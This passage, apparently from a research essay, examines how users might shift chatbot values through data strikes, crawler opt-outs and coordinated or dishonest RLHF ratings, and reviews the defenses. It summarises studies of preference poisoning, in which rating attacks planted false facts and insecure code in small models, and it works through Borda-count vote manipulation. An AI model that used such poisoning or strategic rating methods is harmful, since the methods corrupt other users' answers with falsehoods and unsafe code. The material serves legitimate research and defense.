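In *Data Strikes* (2019), Vincent, Hecht and Sen simulated strikes by users of systems that recommend movies. Their main dataset, MovieLens-1M, has a million ratings of 3,706 movies by 6,040 people. They repeated part of the work on MovieLens-20M, which has 20 times as many. In each simulation, they removed the strikers' ratings, retrained the system and measured how many of the movies people liked still appeared at the top of their recommendation lists.

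The smaller system found 77.4% of these movies when it had all the data. When a random 30% of users went on strike but kept using the service, the figure fell to 76.7%. When the same share left altogether, it fell to 53.9%, because the measure counts every movie the departed users would have liked as a miss.

The strike lowered the system's performance by 0.7 percentage points. Ranking movies by their average rating, with no personalization, lowers it by 1.4 points, so the strike removed half the benefit of personalization. A strike by 37.5% of users reduced performance to the level of a method from 1999.

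Strikes did less damage in the larger dataset. A 30% strike there removed 37% of the benefit of personalization, but most of that loss fell on the strikers, who had given the system nothing to personalize with. People who did not strike lost only 4.2% of the benefit, compared with 25.4% in the smaller dataset. Chatbots can answer a question about immigration quite well without data about the person asking, so strikers would lose little by withholding theirs, and their own losses would add little to the damage. To do more, they would have to make the model worse for other people, and that effect shrinks as datasets grow.

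Targeted strikes did more. Vincent and colleagues had half of a particular group strike, then compared the effect on the other half with the effect on people outside the group:

| Group, half of which strikes | Change in liked movies found: rest of the group | Change in liked movies found: people outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Women | −0.38% | −0.09% |
| Men | −0.71% | −0.64% |
| Under 18 | −0.27% | −0.03% |
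| Horror fans | −0.24% | −0.03% |
| Artists | +0.15% | −0.07% |

A recommender learns what someone will like from people with similar tastes. If horror fans stop rating, few others can supply data about horror, so the remaining horror fans suffer most. Men supplied three quarters of the ratings, and a strike by half of them hurt everyone about equally. Across all the larger groups, strikes by those with more unusual viewing habits tended to have more concentrated effects. But a few extreme cases produced much of that pattern, and it disappeared when the researchers compared ranks instead of raw values. The artists' strike slightly improved the system for the people it was supposed to affect most.

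Some groups also had more or less effect on non-strikers in general than their number of ratings would predict. The most active tenth of users did 1.84 times the expected damage, and retired people did about half the expected damage.

### Giving the data to a rival

A strike has to overcome diminishing returns, since a company with plenty of data barely misses the last tenth of it. A small competitor is in the opposite position. In *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, Vincent and Hecht (2021) simulated a large company with a full dataset and a small one that had only what protesters gave it. They scored the small company by how far it had closed the gap:

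$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{small company's performance} - \text{baseline}}{\text{large company's performance} - \text{baseline}}$$

The baseline is the performance of a system with almost no data. The table gives the smallest tested share of users that closed the gap by a given amount. For images and comments, which had no user labels, the table gives a share of the data instead.

| Task | Full dataset | 50% of gap | 80% of gap | 90% of gap |
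|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending Pinterest items | 1.5 million interactions | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Predicting movie ratings | 10 million ratings | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Classifying images | 50,000 training images | 5% | 20% | 30% |
| Detecting toxic comments | 160,000 comments | 5% | 20% | 40% |

If the protesters also deleted their data from the large company, they gained little. With 30% of users taking part, deletion closed at most another 5% of the gap. With half taking part, it closed another 3% to 9%, depending on the task. Strikes alone achieved much less than contributions at any of these sizes.

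Vincent and Hecht chose models that were cheap to retrain and noted that GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, might be too expensive to study this way. A small company with good data may also lack the money to pretrain a competitive chatbot. If it does have a chatbot, the immigration group might supply a large share of its training conversations and so have a better chance of influencing its values than those of a market leader's chatbot, though the leader's users would still get the same answers as before.

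### Websites that refuse AI crawlers

So far, websites have withdrawn the most data from language models. A site can publish a robots.txt file listing which automated crawlers may collect its pages. Compliance is voluntary, but earlier studies cited in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining.

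Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited websites in August and September 2025 and found that 10.6% refused OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot. The share was 25.2% among the top thousand and 34.2% among the 3,668 news outlets they examined separately. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that the share of reputable news sites refusing at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% by May 2025. Only 9.1% of misinformation sites did so.

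Few ordinary websites opt out of AI training. For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites in October 2026 and found that the share opting out ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Many of these opt-outs were default settings of web platforms and hosting companies, not choices by site owners. Such defaults accounted for 78% of opt-outs in the Czech Republic and 71% in Slovakia, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. The opt-out was active on 60% to 95% of a vendor's sites when the vendor turned it on by default, but on at most 2.1% when owners had to turn it on themselves.

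These rates may be somewhat low, because Lawenda took the sites from Common Crawl, which leaves out sites that block its crawler. In a random sample of all registered Slovak domains, 4.3% of working sites opted out. Even so, the defaults suggest that organizers of a strike by website owners would do better to persuade one large platform than to recruit owners one by one.

### What the missing text costs a model

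Researchers often describe a language model's error, or loss, as a sum of parts, one of which shrinks as the amount of training data *D* grows. Suppose that part is proportional to D<sup>−0.28</sup>. If a strike removes 10% of the data, the part grows by a factor of

$$0.9^{-0.28} \approx 1.03$$

or about 3%. If the data-dependent part makes up a tenth of the total loss, the total rises by only 0.3%. To raise the data-dependent part by 10%, strikers would have to remove about 29% of all the data, and removing half would raise it by about 21%. The calculation treats all text as equally useful, so it describes a random strike and not a targeted one.

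Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, directly measured how a model is affected when websites withhold their data. They took FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed every site that refused AI crawlers as of January 2025, which cut the text by 8%. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on the full collection and the other on the reduced version. Both models processed 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), so the test measured the effect of which text was missing, not of how much text the models processed.

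On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on all the sites averaged 42.5% and the model trained without the restricted ones averaged 42.8%. The team then also removed 1,158 news publishers, about another 4% of the text, and the average was 42.6%. Scores on tests about recent facts and political claims did not drop either. The reduced model did worse on questions about facts in tables and lists, and at recognizing facts altered to deceive it.

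The effect is small partly because other sites republish the same text, and a publisher that removes its own pages can't remove those copies. Before filtering, 0.354% of documents shared a passage of 50 consecutive tokens with a *New York Times* article. After filtering, 0.267% still did.

Blocking Common Crawl's crawler also leaves earlier pages in its archive, because Common Crawl respects a refusal only at the time it collects a page. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that over 20% of the FineWeb-Edu text collected before 2024 came from sites that blocked Common Crawl by August 2025. A developer can remove such material retroactively, and *Apertus* (2025) reports that the team behind the openly documented Apertus models did so. A strike against a developer that doesn't do this affects only new pages.

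Refusals may extend well beyond robots.txt. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) also examined websites' terms of service. According to Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, it found that these terms restricted 45% of C4, another widely used web dataset, compared with 5% for robots.txt alone. If developers had to honor all such terms, the loss could be far greater than in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

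### Contributors and chatbot users

Reddit and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, are rich sources of training text written by volunteers. Reddit users had withheld their work before chatbots arrived. Vincent and colleagues count moderators who shut down their communities as data strikers, and users who moved to the rival sites Voat and Snapzu in 2015 as conscious contributors.

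In June 2023, moderators closed thousands of Reddit communities to protest new charges for access to the site's data, but Reddit kept the charges. In May 2024, after Stack Overflow agreed to supply OpenAI with its content, some users deleted or defaced their own answers. The site restored answers and suspended some of those users. Neither protest aimed to change a model's opinions, and in both cases the platform held the data and could sell access to it over the contributors' objections.

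Chatbot users have a simpler option, the privacy setting that stops a company from training on their conversations. No major AI company appears to publish the share of users who choose it, and surveys suggest that many don't know it exists. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly. Most were unaware that companies could train on their data and that they could opt out.

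*The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) provides the closest available figure for how many people opt out of training. Of the participants asked about the opt-out, 14% said they had used it in earlier conversations about emotional matters. This is not an estimate for chatbot users in general, who may care less about privacy when discussing less personal topics. It also doesn't measure coordinated withholding, since people may opt out only to keep their conversations private.

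### Which way a strike moves a model's values

Suppose a company asks users whether they like an answer that argues for immigration. Ten percent of the raters belong to the immigration group and favor the answer 80% of the time. The rest favor it 50% of the time. Average support is

$$0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.50 = 0.53$$

If the group goes on strike, only the other raters remain, and support for the group's view falls to 50%. In Hardt and colleagues' theory, the best classifier always gives the most common label, so the strike would turn a narrow majority for the group's view into a tie.

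The same happens whenever the strikers like an answer more than other raters do. If a share α of raters favors the answer at rate *p* and everyone else favors it at rate *q*, a strike by the first group changes average support by α(*q* − *p*), which is negative when *p* > *q*. The group would gain if its opponents went on strike instead. For example, if the departing 10% had favored the answer only 20% of the time, support would have risen from 47% to 50%.

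Website restrictions show a similar pattern on a large scale, though no one planned it. Using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news outlets, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 58.0% of politically neutral outlets disallowed GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. They also classified 15,200 websites by whether Democrats or Republicans shared them on Twitter. Of the sites with a balanced audience, 18.5% disallowed GPTBot, compared with about 7% of strongly partisan sites on either side.

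As expected, the strongly partisan share of FineWeb, a large English training dataset drawn from Common Crawl, rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that the restrictions caused this, but a rough calculation suggests that they could have. If all sites supplied equal amounts of text, removing 18.5% of the balanced sites and 7% of the partisan ones would raise the partisan share from 27.7% to about 30.4%. The calculation's weakness is that the removal percentages count sites, not words.

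Publishers who refuse crawlers mostly want payment or control over their work, and presumably few want chatbots to learn more from partisan websites. Nobody has yet trained models on the earlier and later mixtures to see whether their stances differ. Fan and colleagues found almost no general loss in their tests of knowledge and reasoning, but that doesn't rule out a change in values. Their filtered text contained fewer news articles and more personal blogs, though the overall mix hardly changed.

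A data strike can therefore change a model's values, but it fails the test of direction unless the strikers' absence happens to favor their cause. The immigration group could try to avoid this problem by withholding selectively, for example by rating only when the model offers a supportive answer. Its members would then be choosing which ratings to submit, which is a form of strategic rating.

### When a small strike could matter

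The case for strikes is strongest for data that few people can supply. Fan and colleagues found some evidence of this in medicine. They took a model trained only on sites that allow crawling and, during the last part of training, added medical sites that refuse it. In the version trained longest, on 1.7 trillion tokens in total, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.0% on questions about biomedical research and from 44.5% to 46.9% on questions about public health and science. The version trained on 100 billion tokens showed no consistent gain. A strike by medical publishers could therefore lower a model's accuracy on medical questions by a point or two, which is more than the loss on general questions from excluding all the restricted sites.

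Speakers of a small language might have similar leverage. Vincent, Hecht and Sen suggest language groups as a realistic case of people whose data matter a great deal to one another but hardly at all to outsiders. Because less text exists in a small language, each withdrawal also removes a larger share of it. But the speakers themselves would get the worse service. Vincent and colleagues raise this problem for a strike by women, who might refuse to join if it made an important service worse for other women. And if mainly supporters of immigration withdrew, the remaining text in their language would lean against immigration.

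Withholding new writing might also affect models, because developers can't already have a copy of it. Fan and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 questions about details in *New York Times* articles. The model trained on all the sites answered 28.9% correctly, and the one trained without the restricted sites answered 27.5%, so even here the loss was small. A publisher that blocks only training crawlers may also fail to keep its articles out of training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that fewer sites refuse the crawler that fetches pages at a ChatGPT user's request than refuse training crawlers. If OpenAI then trains on the user's conversation, the model can still learn from the article.

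Scarce or fresh data may matter more in negotiations than it does to a model's test scores. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers refuse most AI crawlers but admit OpenAI's, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing agreements. Each of these publishers controls a large archive and can decide alone whether to sell access. Chatbot users would have to recruit thousands of people to withhold anything comparable. A license also covers only the use of the text, so users who wanted to change how a chatbot answers questions about immigration, for example, would have to make that a condition of the deal.

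## Strategic ratings

Users who keep rating answers can influence a model more directly than users on strike. Members of the immigration group could rate only answers about immigration, choose the supportive answer even when they think the neutral one is better, or report the opposite of what they think. How far this moves the model depends on how the developer combines their ratings with everyone else's.

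### From votes to a reward

Chatbots sometimes show a user two answers to the same question and ask which is better. To learn from such votes, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each answer a number, the reward, and assumes that the difference between two rewards determines how often people prefer one answer to the other:

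$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} \quad\text{so}\quad r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P(A \succ B)}{1-P(A \succ B)}$$

The difference in reward is therefore the log-odds of preference. It is 0 if people split evenly and 1.10 if three quarters of them prefer A. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer finds the rewards. Each recorded vote adds a penalty of ln(1 + e<sup>−d</sup>), where *d* is the winner's reward minus the loser's. The penalty is large when the losing answer has the higher reward. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the total penalty.

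Suppose answer A surveys the arguments about immigration evenly and answer B argues for immigration. Ordinary raters prefer A 60% of the time, so A's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If a bloc casts a share α of the votes on this pair and always chooses B, support for A falls to 0.6(1 − α). With a bloc of 10%, support for A is 54% and its lead shrinks to 0.16. If the bloc's share exceeds 16.7%, B has the higher reward.

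A higher reward for answer B doesn't guarantee that the chatbot will usually give it, because the result also depends on how likely the model was to give each answer before training. In the idealized case that Halpern and colleagues analyze, reinforcement learning multiplies the original chance of each answer by e<sup>βr</sup>, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here r is the answer's reward, and β measures how hard the developer pushes the model toward high rewards. The table applies this to an invented model that can answer only A or B and gives A 90% of the time before training.

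| Bloc's share of votes | Support for A | A's lead in reward | How often the model gives A after weak training (β = 1) | How often the model gives A after strong training (β = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.41 | 93% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 54% | 0.16 | 91% | 98% |
| 20% | 48% | −0.08 | 89% | 80% |
| 30% | 42% | −0.32 | 87% | 26% |

Even a 30% bloc hardly changes what users see when training is weak, but with strong training it makes the model usually give the supportive answer. A 10% bloc only slows the model's move toward neutrality, whichever setting the developer uses. Its members would see a more neutral chatbot after the update and might wrongly conclude that their votes did nothing.

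The bloc also needs to be larger when other raters are more united. If they prefer A at rate *q*, the two answers tie when

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{1}{2q}$$

That is 9% of the votes for *q* = 55%, 33% for *q* = 75% and 44% for *q* = 90%.

Much of a bloc's effect comes from sincere voting. If the members of a 10% bloc prefer B 80% of the time and vote sincerely, support for A is 56% and its lead is 0.24. If they always vote for B, the lead drops to 0.16. Sincere voting accounts for about two thirds of the total drop from 0.41, and exaggeration for the other third.

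### Which votes count

The example assumes that the bloc gets to vote on the relevant pair of answers. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a simplified model, training on pooled votes has the same average effect as picking a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice. The proof assumes that people ask the deployed model the same mix of questions as in training. In this model, a bloc's influence on a question depends on its share of the votes on that question, not its share of all votes.

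Votes on answers about immigration may have no effect on a chatbot's stance if both answers take the same stance, as they mostly did in the public datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical analysis of chatbots that agree too readily with their users, similarly shows that only comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them can change the relative reward of the two kinds. If pairs with contrasting stances are also rare in a chatbot's data, coordinated users might seldom see one.

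Whoever assigns answers to raters also has considerable power. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studied this using existing ratings of whether chatbot responses were safe. In one experiment, 104 people each rated three responses, and each response received three ratings. The researchers used people's past ratings to predict who would call which responses unsafe, then assigned responses to get as many "unsafe" ratings as possible. Every rating was honest, and the assignment did not change anyone's workload or the number of men and women who rated each response.

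They trained a model on these ratings and had it judge new responses. In one division of the data, the model marked 72.4% of the responses unsafe, compared with 15.6% when assignments ignored past ratings. In another, the share rose only from 0% to 5.0%. In a test on ratings of road hazards in videos, the researchers could push the predicted ratings up or down by about 3.5 points out of 100.

Chatbot users partly determine which comparisons they rate, since they choose what to ask. The immigration group could ask about immigration often to raise its chance of seeing the relevant comparisons. The company still decides which conversations include a comparison and which answers appear in it.

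The example also assumes that every vote counts equally, but developers have good reasons to weight votes differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that leaving out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes judging anonymous users' reliability by whether they prefer the better of two models. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) presents a scoring method that reduces partisan voters' influence on the notes users attach to social media posts. But strategic votes are difficult to detect when a group spreads them among its members or mixes them with honest ones, according to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), which concerns votes that rank competing models.

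Choosing these weights means deciding whose opinion matters. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that people affected by a system should have a say in how developers reconcile conflicting labels. They write that a small number of decision-makers now make most of these choices.

### The Borda count and the incentive to lie

Raters can gain by misreporting their preferences when a chatbot has three or more possible answers, but not when it has only two. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trace this to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often, on average, voters prefer it to the others. They prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks answers in the same order when raters disagree.

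The proof uses the fact that, when the reward model best fits the votes, each answer's average predicted win rate against the other answers equals its actual average win rate. A higher reward always means a higher predicted average, so the rewards rank the answers in the same order as their actual averages. The theorem assumes unlimited votes and a reward model that can assign any reward to any answer.

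An invented example with 100 raters shows how a bloc could exploit this. The chatbot can give an answer that is neutral on immigration, supportive of it or opposed to it. A bloc of 40 raters ranks the answers supportive, neutral, opposed. Another 45 rank them neutral, supportive, opposed, and the remaining 15 rank them opposed, neutral, supportive. If everyone ranks honestly, the neutral answer wins. If the bloc falsely ranks the opposed answer above the neutral one, the neutral answer's score falls enough for the supportive answer to win.

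The same lie can backfire when opposition is strong. Suppose there are 40 opponents, who again rank the answers in the order opposed, neutral, supportive. Suppose also that only 20 people put the neutral answer first, and that half of them put the supportive answer second. The bloc's lie then gives first place to the answer its members like least.

| Answer | Weak opposition, all honest | Weak opposition, bloc lies | Strong opposition, all honest | Strong opposition, bloc lies |
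|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | **72.5%** | 52.5% | **60%** | 40% |
| Supportive | 62.5% | **62.5%** | 45% | 45% |
| Opposed | 15% | 35% | 45% | **65%** |

*Average share of votes against the other two answers, with the winner in bold.*

To use this trick, the bloc would have to know roughly how everyone else votes, which a company is unlikely to publish. Its members would also have to see comparisons between the neutral and opposed answers. A reward model also generalizes to new questions, so votes for anti-immigration answers on one topic could make such answers more likely on others. A group that lacks this information is much safer voting honestly and often.

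Some developers first reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority verdict. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win. In the case of weak opposition, the bloc's lie would then produce a three-way tie. In the earlier example with two answers, a 10% bloc would have no effect because the majority would still prefer A, while a bloc just above 16.7% would reverse the verdict. Majority verdicts require several votes on the same pair. Developers can get these from hired raters, but chatbot users mostly see answers that nobody else has seen.

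The Borda count also works against a group that wants the model to take sides. According to Halpern and colleagues, it favors answers that most people find acceptable over those that attract both strong support and strong opposition. It therefore tends to favor an even-handed answer about immigration over an argument for immigration. A single honest vote also can't show how much a rater cares.

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and mildly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, although the information matters greatly to the minority who need it. If members of such a minority understood the voting rule, they would have a motive to exaggerate their preferences.

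### Can training reward honesty?

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) asked whether a developer could remove this motive. They call a training method strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters report. In their setup, *k* raters each judge *n* pairs of answers. A rater's true opinion is a set of weights on known features of an answer, which might include its length or its stance on immigration. A dishonest rater votes as if they had different weights. The developer wants the model that satisfies the raters most on average, which economists call maximizing social welfare.

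The team studied two existing methods designed for raters who disagree, both of which raters can manipulate. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximizes a cautious estimate of the raters' average satisfaction, while MaxMin-RLHF maximizes the satisfaction of whoever is least satisfied.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that under Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, leave the trained model with almost none of the possible welfare. In their example, one rater strongly disagrees with everyone else and overstates a preference about a feature that nobody, including that rater, cares about. This gives the rater great influence over which model the method selects. The example shows that the method offers no general protection against dishonest raters, but it does not show how much harm a typical one would do.

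Fully preventing strategic ratings can make a model serve its raters much worse. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, shows that any voting rule that no voter can manipulate either always follows one particular voter or only ever chooses between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a strategyproof training method could be used as such a voting rule, so it has the same limitation. Everyone else may want the opposite of what the one rater wants, or everyone may dislike both of the fixed answers. In the worst case, a model trained on ratings from *k* people therefore achieves at most 1/*k* of the possible welfare, or 1% with 100 raters.

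The team then made extra assumptions that allow a method to come close to strategyproofness at a lower cost. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from that rater's own votes.
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. For each feature, take the median across raters, allowing for every plausible set of weights.
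4. Choose the model that does best under the least favorable of these medians.

Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose five raters' weights on support for immigration are −1, 0, 1, 1 and 2. The mean is 0.6 and the median is 1. If the first rater claims a weight of −100, the mean falls to −19.2 but the median stays at 1.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Raters' opinions must be weighted sums of features that the developer already knows. The developer must be able to set each feature of the model's average behavior independently, for example by making the model more supportive of immigration without making it wordier. Each rater's votes must cover the full range of models that training might produce. The developer must also know which votes came from the same person. Anthropic says it detaches feedback from users' identities, so it would need another way to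 group each person's votes.

The amount of data is a further obstacle. With *d* features, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the results are

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} \qquad \text{loss of welfare} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

κ and κ\* are smaller when raters' votes cover the relevant models well. Quadrupling the number of votes per rater halves the limit on what a liar can gain. The last term grows with the number of raters, so if there were ten times as many raters, each would have to cast 100 times as many votes to keep it the same. A small panel of paid raters might be able to cast enough votes, but most chatbot users rate too few answers.

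The guarantee also covers only a single rater who lies while the others' votes stay the same, not a bloc that plans its votes together. Nor does using a median stop a campaign from shifting the result by recruiting sincere supporters. If 100 raters are lined up by how strongly they favor immigration, and 20 people who favor it even more strongly join the end of the line, the median moves from about the 50th person to about the 60th.

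Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a more favorable conclusion about ordinary training. If the model in effect follows a random rater on each question, a rater's lie matters only when the model happens to follow that rater, and the model then gives an answer the rater likes less, so honesty is the best strategy. This result requires raters who always choose the answer they prefer, and a rating form that records which answer they prefer but not by how much. It also applies to a model that roughly reproduces the split in the votes. The lie in the Borda example worked because the answer with the highest reward won outright, which is closer to what happens when a developer trains a model heavily to maximize reward.

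They also studied how much welfare the random-rater approach loses. In theory, the loss can be almost total if a few people feel strongly and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. In four sets of real choices, including 2,387 people's preferences between chatbot answers, the approach lost only a limited fraction of the possible welfare. Severe losses may therefore be uncommon, although neither team tested an organized campaign.

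### What raters changed in *LLM Hypnosis*

The theory leaves open whether ordinary users, who can't write the chatbot's answers, could teach it something specific. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) tested this mainly on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and checked the results on another model of similar size. The simulated attacker could only ask questions and rate the answers. It got the model to produce false claims or insecure code and rated those answers positively. The researchers mixed these ratings with ordinary ones and trained the model with KTO, a form of preference optimization that learns from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single answers and doesn't need pairs of answers to compare.

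In one test, 10% of the 2,000 training examples were hostile. The false claim was about an animal the researchers had invented. In multiple-choice questions, the model chose this claim 5% of the time before the attack and 51% or 65% of the time afterward, depending on which version of the attack was used. Its score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only such scores would not have noticed the attack.

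The researchers also tried to plant false financial news while varying the number of ordinary ratings. With 100 hostile ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false story 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any hostile ratings. The researchers conclude that success depends mainly on the number of hostile ratings and much less on their share of the data. They argue that ordinary ratings have little to do with the false claim and so do not cancel the hostile ones.

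Given this explanation, the result is only limited evidence that coordinated users can steer a model's values. The group faced almost no competing feedback on the false claims, as with the rare signals in Hardt and colleagues' theory, but many users would rate against it on immigration.

The attack was also much weaker when the model wrote freely. In datasets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, the false claims about the animal and the news did not carry over to open questions, even when up to 40% of the examples were hostile. With 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers. Limits on what the attacker could do seem to explain much of the attack's weakness here. When the researchers put false answers directly into the training data, which ordinary users can't do, the model repeated them in 93% of its free responses.

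Insecure code was easier to teach. After training with 10% hostile examples, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of its free responses. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has already learned. Values may be similarly easy to shift, since a chatbot that usually stays neutral on immigration can already argue for it. That would fit the finding in *Value Drifts* that preference training works better when the model already gives the preferred answer fairly often. The idea remains untested for values, because *LLM Hypnosis* covered facts and code but not opinions.

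The training method also made a large difference. When the researchers used DPO on the same data, the false claim about the animal appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of free-form answers. They describe DPO's effects as comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below KTO's 51% to 65%. A developer's choice between these two standard methods could therefore matter more than the number of hostile users.

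Hillel and colleagues showed that ratings from ordinary accounts can change more than a model's style, at least in small models whose developers train on those ratings without filtering them. They did not test a commercial system, and they acknowledge that companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't examine. No other team appears to have repeated the experiment.

### Limiting the effect of hostile votes

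Researchers have also begun to calculate how many votes an attacker needs. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther et al., 2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the number of planted comparisons needed to make a model behave in a chosen way. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) considers an attacker who can only reverse existing votes, and gives conditions under which no attack with a given number of reversals can succeed.

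Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, turn this kind of analysis into a defense for DPO. In the simplified models they study, reversing a vote changes the training signal by a fixed amount that the developer can calculate in advance:

$$s = c\,\lVert \psi(y_1) - \psi(y_2) \rVert$$

Here ψ lists the features of an answer to the question, *c* is a training setting, and the bars denote the distance between the two answers' features. A dishonest vote can therefore do the most damage on pairs whose answers differ most. If the developer expects at most *K* reversed votes, one version of the defense removes the *K* pairs with the largest *s*, and another gives such pairs less weight. Neither version tries to identify dishonest raters.

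Yang and colleagues prove that the result then stays within a calculable distance of what honest votes would have produced, if training stays close enough to its starting point. On three public datasets, removing pairs helped most when the reversed votes fell on high-impact pairs. The developer has to guess *K*, and removing pairs loses honest information if there is no attack. The proofs cover a simplified class of models, not full language models, and the team has done only preliminary experiments with small models outside that class.

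This defense could make it harder for a developer to learn about values. Pairs whose answers take opposite stances on immigration may be among those that differ most. Removing them would stop a hostile bloc, but it could also discard the honest votes that are most informative about what people want the model to say.

Developers could also change the voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda-like averaging, along with feedback that records more than a single choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the votes as they are but train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. A wide range indicates that raters disagree. The developer can judge each answer by the low end of its range, which penalizes answers that some raters strongly dislike.

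They tried this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The most successful cautious version did so for 13.4%, but its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. If a developer applied the same caution to political answers, a minority could lower an answer's score by disagreeing with the majority. The immigration group would then find it easier to stop the chatbot from arguing against immigration than to make it argue for immigration.

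## What user feedback did to chatbots in service

The experiments on strategic ratings used small models that had no public users. Meta and OpenAI have described what happened when they trained widely used chatbots on users' reactions, Meta in a controlled test and OpenAI in a ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days. The reactions changed Meta's chatbot and probably helped to change OpenAI's, but nobody had organized the users who gave them.

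### Hearts at Meta

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to add a heart to it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these hearts into a training signal. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts better predicted whether new users would return. New users whose rate of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up ratings went with 5% higher odds.

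Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. The team assembled a million examples to train a reward model and raised the share with hearts to 10%. Each example contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the chatbot's answer and a label for whether the answer got a heart. The reward model learned to predict the chance that any answer would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts received in live tests.

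The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
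| Change in hearts from live users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so these gains are small in absolute terms. Users gave about 1,000 hearts per million answers to the first version, 1,097 to the second and 1,280 to the third. The size of the smaller gain is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 187 extra hearts per million answers.

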